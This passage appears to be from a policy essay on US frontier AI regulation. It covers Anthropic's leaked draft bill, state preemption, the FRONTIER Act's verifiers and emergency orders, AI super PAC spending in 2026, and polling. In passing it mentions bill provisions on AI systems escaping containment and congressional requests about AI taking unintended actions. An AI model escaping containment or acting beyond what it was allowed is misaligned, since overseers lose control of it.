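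Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the September accord, but Parekh writes that Huang and Amodei have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. Amodei wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, which are Nvidia's main product. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz has argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate how models are developed.

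### From general support to a particular bill

The companies all support independent testing, but they disagreed about a Massachusetts Senate proposal to require it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. At least one company that favoured outside testing in principle therefore did not favour this version.

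A company can sincerely want a national rule and oppose a state one. But while Congress has passed nothing, opposing the state rule in practice means choosing to have no rule for now. The Massachusetts provision may fail anyway. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that it was still stuck in negotiations between the two chambers in early December and will lapse if they do not finish by 5 January.

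Anthropic has supported several bills, including SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Supporting a specific bill is stronger evidence that a company wants binding rules than publishing an essay, because lawmakers can use the endorsement to win votes. But these laws mainly require developers to publish safety policies and report incidents, and Anthropic was already publishing its policy voluntarily, so they required little new of it.

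### The leaked draft

On 16 October, Politico published details of a confidential draft bill that Anthropic's staff had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the proposals in the June framework. The draft was weaker than the framework in several ways.

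The framework called for "qualified" evaluators. The draft required them to register with the Commerce Department and let developers pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found no licensing or quality standards in the draft, so evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

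The framework also called for more power to block dangerous models than existing law or any bill in Congress provided. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court to block a model, and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

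The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic had said in June that Congress should do this only in exchange for a strong federal law. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not have set standards for evaluators or for safe models as the technology changed. But Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in a few areas, including company security and AI systems that escape containment.

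Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the ideas about pacing were too new to include. He promised to revise the language on state law and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds, which came from California law. He defended a meaningful role for the courts, but said the standard of proof should not be so high that officials could never use the power.

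Cimino also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a law that did not constrain state or federal regulation. If he is right, those members may vote for an AI law only if it overrides state law, whatever the developers want. An AI law could then fail even if every major developer accepted it. Developers' acceptance might therefore be necessary, as under the passage claim, but not sufficient.

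Mowshowitz thought the reply missed the main problem, which was that some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. A court can weigh harms against benefits when the danger is an unsafe workplace, but for frontier AI he wanted officials to be able to halt a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. He noted that the government had already blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 model in an improvised way, and thought a formal procedure would be much better.

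On 7 December, Amodei gave his own account. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he had not read the draft. He said that congressional offices had asked for legislative language, but his team had gone further than it was supposed to, and the draft's wording on state law was too broad. He also said that Anthropic's position had not changed. Even on this account, Anthropic's staff had been offering Congress a weaker law than the one their chief executive was asking for in public.

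### The case that their support is self-serving

Regulatory capture is easiest to see in the cost of compliance. Suppose audits and risk reports cost any developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. The larger company might be willing to pay if the rule kept the start-up out of its market.

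David Sacks made this argument against Amodei's November proposals. He said big laboratories can absorb such fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses are now adopting. If each custom model needed its own assessment, a company that built forty might have to pay for forty assessments, while a big laboratory with one model family would pay for one.

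*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) argues that Anthropic has consistently asked for the kind of regulation that gives it an advantage over its competitors, though Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes. Anthropic was ahead of those competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. It wants the government to require testing and auditing of the kind it already does, which would cost it almost nothing but force its rivals to pay to catch up. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals if they ever hinder it.

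Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators will depend on the company's backers if those backers pay them that much, and will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fifth as much as the staff they work beside. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor before the energy company collapsed. He would rather the government enforced the rules, and cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's argument that the agency could already be much more aggressive.

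Warnings about powerful AI may also be good marketing. Scientific American reported that Anthropic called for a pause in 2026 days after it confidentially filed to go public, and soon after investors valued it at nearly $1 trillion. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI. When Amodei announced the 14-day wait, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but the rise doesn't suggest that investors expected the wait to cost the company much.

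### How much the exemptions answer

The published proposals exempt most of the firms Sacks is worried about. A bank that adapted a model for its own staff would fall outside Anthropic's framework unless it earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. The start-up in the compliance example, with revenue of $100 million, would pay nothing unless its research spending passed that $1 billion threshold.

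Start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them from higher compliance burdens, according to Lawfare, which suggests paying more attention to companies' actual experience than to the wording of any one bill. Regulation could also burden exempt firms indirectly. If a regulator delays Anthropic's next model, a start-up that builds its product on that model has to wait too. Large customers may demand the same audits from small suppliers that the law requires of large developers. A company approaching $500 million in AI revenue may sell itself to a larger one rather than take on the new duties alone.

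Exempting small firms can also leave dangerous models uncovered. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. If the effectiveness claim is true for biological weapons, for example, an exempt developer with a capable model could undo much of the benefit of binding the largest developers. Lawmakers therefore can't fully satisfy both those who fear regulatory capture and those who fear holdouts. Anthropic's two financial tests are a reasonable compromise, because a developer that spends more than $1 billion on AI research can afford an audit even if it has no customers yet.

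Some of the proposed rules would also burden the leaders most. A penalty based on worldwide revenue would be larger for bigger companies, and a capability limit of the kind OpenAI proposes would bind the most advanced developer first. If that developer were six months ahead and needed six months to prove its safeguards, its rivals would have caught up by the time it could resume advancing. Such a limit would be an odd way for the leader to protect its position, though a cynic might say it suits OpenAI, since Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI at its own game.

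A proposal can also serve its author's interests and still be right. DuPont expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs, and the treaty it supported still protected the ozone layer. Opponents of AI regulation have interests too, since chipmakers and start-up investors could lose money if development slowed, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong either. Lawmakers still have to ask whether a rule would prevent more harm than it caused, and whether they could get the same safety with less damage to competition.

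### What would tell the two readings apart

Critics suspect Anthropic of different motives. Sacks thinks it wants heavy rules that only large companies can afford. Hashim thinks it wants light rules that protect it from the government, and quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic is more afraid of officials enforcing rules against it than worried about their ability to enforce rules against everyone. The leaked draft fits Hashim's suspicion much better, because it lets auditors certify themselves and compete on price. A company trying to drive out start-ups with compliance costs would be unlikely to allow that.

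Subsidizing smaller developers' compliance would be a better test of Sacks's suspicion. Suppose Congress paid for their audits through a levy on the largest developers. Small firms would still have to be safe, but would no longer face a cost that only the largest could afford. A large developer that cared about safety should accept this, while one that wanted to burden its competitors would no longer have a reason to support the rule. Whether a company supports exempting small firms tells us less, because it might sincerely object that an exempt rival was dangerous.

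Lawmakers could test the suspicion that Anthropic wants light rules by offering it a bill that gives it less control. The bill could have the government choose the evaluators and pay them from a common fund, which would also answer part of Karpf's objection. It could also let officials halt a model before a court hearing, and states could still pass stricter rules. Anthropic might have good reasons to resist one of these provisions, since it has already seen the government block a model in an improvised way, but its public support for strong regulation would be hard to believe if it resisted all of them.

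The conditions companies attach to their support also matter. EconoTimes reports that Amodei thinks a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but opposes a pause by the industry alone. A company sincerely willing to stop if others did would take this position, but so might an insincere one that expected the other countries never to join. Anthropic's behaviour on rules that need no foreign cooperation, such as the 60- to 90-day wait, is therefore better evidence of its sincerity. It could put the wait into a draft bill and lobby for it as hard as it lobbies on state law. Amodei has said he will join the company's lobbying in the coming months.

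## Why has the US Congress not passed a frontier AI law?

The main obstacle in Congress has been a dispute over how far federal law should override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. For example, a federal law might require developers to report accidents within 72 hours, while one state requires a report within 24. The state's stricter deadline would stand if the federal law set a floor, but would be void if it set a ceiling. Industry groups mostly want a ceiling, so that companies have one set of rules to follow. Many safety advocates want a floor, or no preemption at all.

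A federal law can set a ceiling, which bars states from adding stricter rules, or a floor, which lets them add stricter rules. Both can bind exactly the same developers, so a company that worried only about rivals escaping the rules could accept either. The claim that companies are willing to be regulated if their rivals are too therefore doesn't explain why industry resists a floor. Companies that resist it are worried about having to follow several sets of rules, or about how strict the toughest state will be.

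### Four attempts to override the states

In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could have passed the moratorium without any Democrats if their own senators had stayed united. Instead, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise fell apart. Still, an obvious weakness of the proposal was that it freed companies from state rules without giving the public any federal rules in return.

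President Trump tried again that November, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". According to S&P Global (2025), Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also backed a moratorium, which supporters hoped to attach to the annual defence bill or put in an executive order. On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* described a leaked draft of the order in which the Commerce Department would choose laws for the task force to challenge. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order gave companies the prospect of lawsuits against state laws, with no certainty about the result.

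In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It offered industry federal rules in place of many state ones, but gave Democrats little reason to vote for it. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, pointed out that preempting state laws would require a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

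Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered such a deal on 4 June. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, frontier developers would have had to publish safety information, report serious incidents and undergo regular outside audits. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compared the transparency and reporting duties to those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The audit requirement went further than those state laws, and the draft put a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in charge of the audits.

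House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override of state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. His group was already running advertisements in Trahan's state. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return".

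That last phrase was unfair, because audits of frontier developers would have been new. But the sponsors had asked for concessions across most of AI policy while offering safeguards in only a small part of it. The audits would have done little for a parent worried about chatbots or a worker worried about hiring software, whose state protections seemed to be at risk.

### What preemption is supposed to be worth

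The best-known figure in the debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI rules with a ten-year pause would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

About $561 billion of the total is extra tax revenue. Wagener expects businesses to adopt AI faster without state rules, which would raise productivity and therefore tax revenue. The federal government collects roughly 17% of national output in tax, so this gain implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output over the decade, or a little under 1% of national output in that period. That is a very large effect to attribute to state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

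Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them. Many of those 131 presumably have nothing to do with frontier developers. A law that replaced only the state rules on catastrophic risk would leave the other rules, and their costs to businesses, in place. The $600 billion is therefore not an estimate of what a frontier AI law would save.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

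Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising their draft. On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more sponsors from each party. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and gives them more duties as their revenue and AI spending rise.

| Tier | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a report on each new model's uses, restrictions and risk assessments by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
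| Large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register with the government; summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large developers | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the company's precautions are good enough |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. This official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

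**Verification.** Before licensing a verification organisation, the under secretary would have to find that it was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for judging developers. At least every six months, the verifier would send its findings to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether the plan was adequate.

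The verifier tests whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $1 billion, so it passes if it brings benefits worth $5 billion. A later model that brings benefits worth $50 billion could pass with nearly fifty times the first model's risk. The test therefore allows more risk as AI becomes more useful, even though a disaster could harm people who got none of the benefits.

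The developer would choose and pay its verifier, the arrangement Karpf criticised when he compared embedded evaluators to Enron's auditor. Victims of a disaster could sue the verifier only for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. But the government would have to revoke the verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The risk of losing its licence would give the verifier good reason to report problems, even if that annoyed the developer.

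A developer would have to report a critical incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Violating these duties could cost the developer $1 million a day.

**Emergency orders.** The commerce secretary could first suspend a model through a provisional order, based only on a preliminary decision that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This order would take effect when the developer received it and could last 45 days. The developer could ask the secretary for a hearing, but courts could review the order at that stage only on constitutional grounds. A final order, with written findings, could last another 90 days, and the developer could challenge it in the federal court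 in Washington. Together, the two orders could stop work on a model for 135 days before the secretary had to make a new finding.

Anthropic's leaked draft, by contrast, would require officials to persuade a court before they could block anything. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), an order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

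Developers would get some protection in return. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That would prevent some of the improvised blocking Anthropic has already experienced, but it might also give a president a reason to dislike the bill.

The July bill's preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The bill doesn't define "new", but Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their laws on child protection, the use of AI and government purchases, as well as their consumer protection and privacy laws where these apply to users. Their attorneys general could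 also sue to enforce the main federal duties. The July clause was therefore much narrower than the June one, but it had no expiry date.

The bill also had a serious timing problem. If it had become law on 1 July 2027, states would have lost their power at once, but large developers would have had until July 2028 to publish their frameworks. If the government had then licensed the first verifier in mid-2028, the very largest developers could have waited until mid-2029 to hire one. Amodei fears that a dangerous swarm of AI agents could be possible within six to twelve months. Officials could have used the emergency power immediately, but without the verifiers who were supposed to warn them.

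### From a ceiling to a floor

The narrower override won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because it would have stopped states from passing even light transparency rules. In August it backed the new bill as "the best proposal (so far)" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it by far the best AI safety bill in any jurisdiction, though he thought it would be hard to pass.

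The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready, which would fix the timing problem. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to overriding state laws and complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. The June draft had included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. They may have disappeared because the sponsors kept only the parts of that draft concerned with commerce.

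On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of an updated version of the bill, which would make the federal law a minimum standard instead of a maximum. States could keep laws that protect people better. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, said the full text would follow. Ten days later she had still not released it, so nobody could check how the bill would decide which of two different laws was more protective. That may be harder than comparing deadlines if, for example, one law requires more frequent audits and the other more thorough ones.

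The change removes much of what the bill offered industry. A developer can't train a separate model for each state, so a strict California rule on training would in practice apply to the whole country. The change also conflicts with what the sponsors said in July. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) promised a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations, and the Democratic sponsor Scott Peters praised the bill for the same reason. Trahan's revision should reassure the groups that opposed the June draft but could lose the Republicans who joined to get a single standard.

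### Whom the bill covers and who supports it

The bill names no companies. Tech Times listed OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the developers that the June draft's audits would reach. All four almost certainly meet the July bill's top thresholds too, because it counts affiliates' revenue and spending. Google's revenue and spending therefore count towards DeepMind's, and SpaceX's count towards xAI's. Meta and Microsoft are easily large enough, and would also qualify if they have trained a model above the computing threshold. The bill could also cover a Chinese developer that does business in the United States, though American officials might struggle to enforce it against one.

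Almost every major American developer would therefore be bound, and most would be in the top tier. Congress is not stuck over whether to regulate some of them and exempt their rivals.

Support from the companies is much less clear. *What They're Saying*, a July release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes nine organisations that praised the bill. All are research institutes or advocacy groups, and neither CCIA nor any frontier developer is among them. In the autumn, Anthropic's staff were showing congressional offices a draft of their own. This suggests that the company wanted something different from the FRONTIER Act, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic opposed it.

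### Stricter proposals

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also from 19 November, the office of Representative Sara Jacobs announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs and Don Beyer are Democrats, and Celeste Maloy is a Republican. The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that the government would decide what counts as safe. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would write its own framework, within federal minimum requirements, and a private verifier would judge it.

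This is closer to what Amodei asked for in November than the FRONTIER Act is, because he also wants a limit on the pace of development. It would give officials more power over ordinary releases, which the White House is likely to oppose.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would go furthest. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), he declared a national emergency over AI and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. An American pause would cover most of the leading developers, but how long it delayed advanced AI would depend on how far behind Chinese developers were. Amodei opposes stopping development partly for this reason.

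### Where a bill can fail

A bill usually has to get through a committee first, and the chair can decline to take it up. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee. In early September it was still waiting at Energy and Commerce. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

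In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so a party with 51 seats would need nine senators from the other side. Budget bills avoid this requirement, but only for provisions that mainly concern taxes and spending, and a licensing system for AI verifiers would be hard to fit into one. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium tried to pass it through a budget bill, but it still failed.

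If Congress passes a bill, the president can still veto it. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Congress can override a veto with two thirds of each chamber (67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes). A party with 51 Senate seats would need 16 votes from outside the party.

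Supporters of regulation can also defeat a bill by disagreeing with one another. Trump wants a single national standard, which Congress can't easily pass without Democratic votes in the Senate. Democrats want binding safety rules but would struggle to enact them without Trump's signature. The two sides could therefore trade, but Republicans want a federal standard that states can't exceed, and the reaction to the June draft showed how many Democrats and advocacy groups would resist that. Congress could compromise by replacing state laws only after the federal audits have begun, as AVERI suggested, and by letting the override expire after a few years unless Congress renews it.

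This record fits poorly with the passage claim. Technology companies wanted preemption in 2025 and lost by 98 votes, even though their allies controlled both chambers and the White House. In 2026 several leading developers asked for binding rules, but Congress passed none. Industry support is clearly not enough to pass a law. It is harder to say whether that support is necessary, because the FRONTIER Act never reached a floor vote in which developers could have tried to defeat it.

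### What changes in January 2027

When Democrats take control of both chambers, they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings and votes. Trahan plans to push for independent evaluation of leading models, and separately for a law making clear that companies can be liable when their AI systems cause harm. Zoe Lofgren of California wants to chair the House Science Committee, one of the two committees that received the FRONTIER Act. She says Democrats will seek responsible regulation while encouraging innovation.

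Committees can also make executives testify. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants them to testify under oath. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI had taken unintended actions. The companies could more easily ignore such letters while Democrats were in the minority. A committee majority can follow up with subpoenas, so Congress may learn more about accidents next year even if it passes no law.

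Frontier safety will compete with other AI issues for Congress's time. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, has named protecting consumers from the electricity costs of data centres as a priority. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies. A Democratic majority would have the power to bring a deal to a vote, but it might also be less willing to accept a federal limit on how strict state laws can be, which would make a deal with Republicans harder to reach.

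The 60-vote requirement and the veto will remain. McQue (2026) expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*. Democrats' best route may be to attach AI rules to a bill Congress must pass every year, such as the defence authorisation bill. Trump would then have to accept the rules or veto the whole bill. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try this, and that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate".

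But an annual bill also needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could refuse to support it unless Democrats removed the AI rules or added a limit on how strict state laws can be. Requirements for audits and incident reports seem most likely to survive that negotiation, since three House Republicans have already sponsored them. A limit on the pace of development has much less support, and the developers that say they want one would probably have to persuade Republican senators themselves.

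## Do campaign money, public opinion and accidents change what can pass?

Developers do not vote in Congress, so the passage claim holds only if they can stop a bill some other way, and campaign money is an obvious one. In the 2026 midterms, super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. (A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) Members who expect that money to go to their opponents may drop a bill that most voters want. Public pressure could persuade them to keep supporting it, and an accident could make them fear doing nothing more than they fear attack ads.

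### Two networks

Leading the Future, the larger network, began in August 2025. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million (Sataua, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, 2026). By April 2026 it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). It supports Democrats through a group called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. It wants light regulation and, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), a single national framework that overrides state laws.

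Public First started a few months later to oppose it, and also has an arm for each party. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. WYSU (2026) quotes the nonprofit as opposing federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that nobody could spend its money on elections. This condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift for policy work can free other donors' money for campaigning.

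Both networks accept some federal rules. They disagree most about what should happen to state laws, the same dispute that has stalled Congress. This may explain why Brockman funded Leading the Future and then signed OpenAI's November memo calling for limits on how capable AI becomes. Someone who wants one national law could do both, although a capability limit does not seem like "light regulation."

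### The campaign against Alex Bores

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. In June he ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress and lost. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, about 42% of everything they spent on primaries. Sataua's later figures are slightly higher, with about $15 million from Public First for Bores and more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him. Outside spending by all groups passed $40 million, the most in any House primary of the cycle.

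Nearly twice as much of the networks' money supported Bores as opposed him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Leading the Future therefore kept one supporter of AI rules out of Congress and probably got another in his place, though other legislators might still conclude that writing an AI law could end their careers. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that the network had not celebrated the result, which he took as a sign that it knew it was not responsible (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

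Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won in June. The White House had pressed him to drop a state bill on AI transparency, and he responded by attacking AI money in his state senate campaign. These two cases suggest that a politician who fights the industry can still win, or at least lose to someone with similar views. They don't show that the threat is empty, because few candidates could count on $15 million in their defence, and nobody can observe the bills that legislators decided not to write.

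### What happened in November

The table shows the general election results for eight of the races the networks spent money on. The figures come from Sataua and from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Molly White runs Tech Influence Watch, which tracks this spending.

| Network | Bet | Approximate spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | For Darline Graham (Republican), South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million, including money from a group that promotes data centres | Lost |
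| Leading the Future | For Aaron Flint (Republican), Montana 1st District | $590,000 | Lost |
| Leading the Future | For Laurie Buckhout (Republican), North Carolina 1st District | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Leading the Future | For Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), Florida 25th District | $260,000 | Won |
| Public First | For Rhett Marques (Republican), Alabama 2nd District | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
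| Public First | For Scott Singer (Republican), Florida 25th District | $857,000 | Lost |
| Public First | Against Gabe Evans (Republican), Colorado 8th District | $600,000 | Won (Evans lost) |
| Public First | For Pete Ricketts (Republican), Nebraska Senate | $270,000 | Won |

Party explains the results in the table much better than AI policy does. A Democrat was on the ballot in six of these seven races and won all six. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat won with backing from the network that wants light regulation, against a Republican backed by the network that wants stronger safeguards. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the candidates it backed did only slightly better than those its rival backed.

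Democrats won almost everywhere that night, including Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas. Cryptocurrency groups spent more than $170 million on the midterms, and several of their best-known candidates lost (Grigera Naón 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). Elon Musk's pick in Texas also lost (Gioino 2026, *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*). To find out whether AI money hurt Darline Graham, you would have to compare her with similar Republicans who didn't receive any, and many of them lost too.

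South Carolina is still the best evidence that AI affected a race. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", so the donations became part of the argument against her. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races. Ballot measures are clearer evidence than candidates' results because voters decide on one question at a time, and Stan reports that they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41. These votes show strong opposition to data centres, but a rule on frontier models would not lower anyone's electricity bill or stop a data centre being built nearby, so that opposition may not translate into support for one.

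### Why win rates mislead

Super PACs can raise their win rates by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to losing sides.

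AI groups also favoured safe seats in the autumn. Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that three Republicans backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries in seats where they were almost certain to win the general election. One of the three was in North Carolina, where Buckhout went on to lose.

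A candidate's win with AI money doesn't show that voters like the donors' policies, either. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an American Mission advertisement that called congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Gober won his primary, but the advertisement gave voters no information about his views on regulating OpenAI.

Money given to safe candidates can still affect legislation. A member who was always going to win may remember who helped and take a donor's call before a committee vote. The incoming Democratic majority received a lot of this help. On the eve of the election, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counted $50.2 million of AI spending that benefited Democrats and $28.8 million that benefited Republicans. Some of that money should cancel out, because the two networks want different laws. The midterms are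 therefore fairly good evidence that the industry cannot reliably choose who sits in Congress, but much weaker evidence about whether it can block a bill there. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What the public wants, and how much it matters at the vote

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Majorities of both parties chose too little (80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans).

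In a second poll, of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

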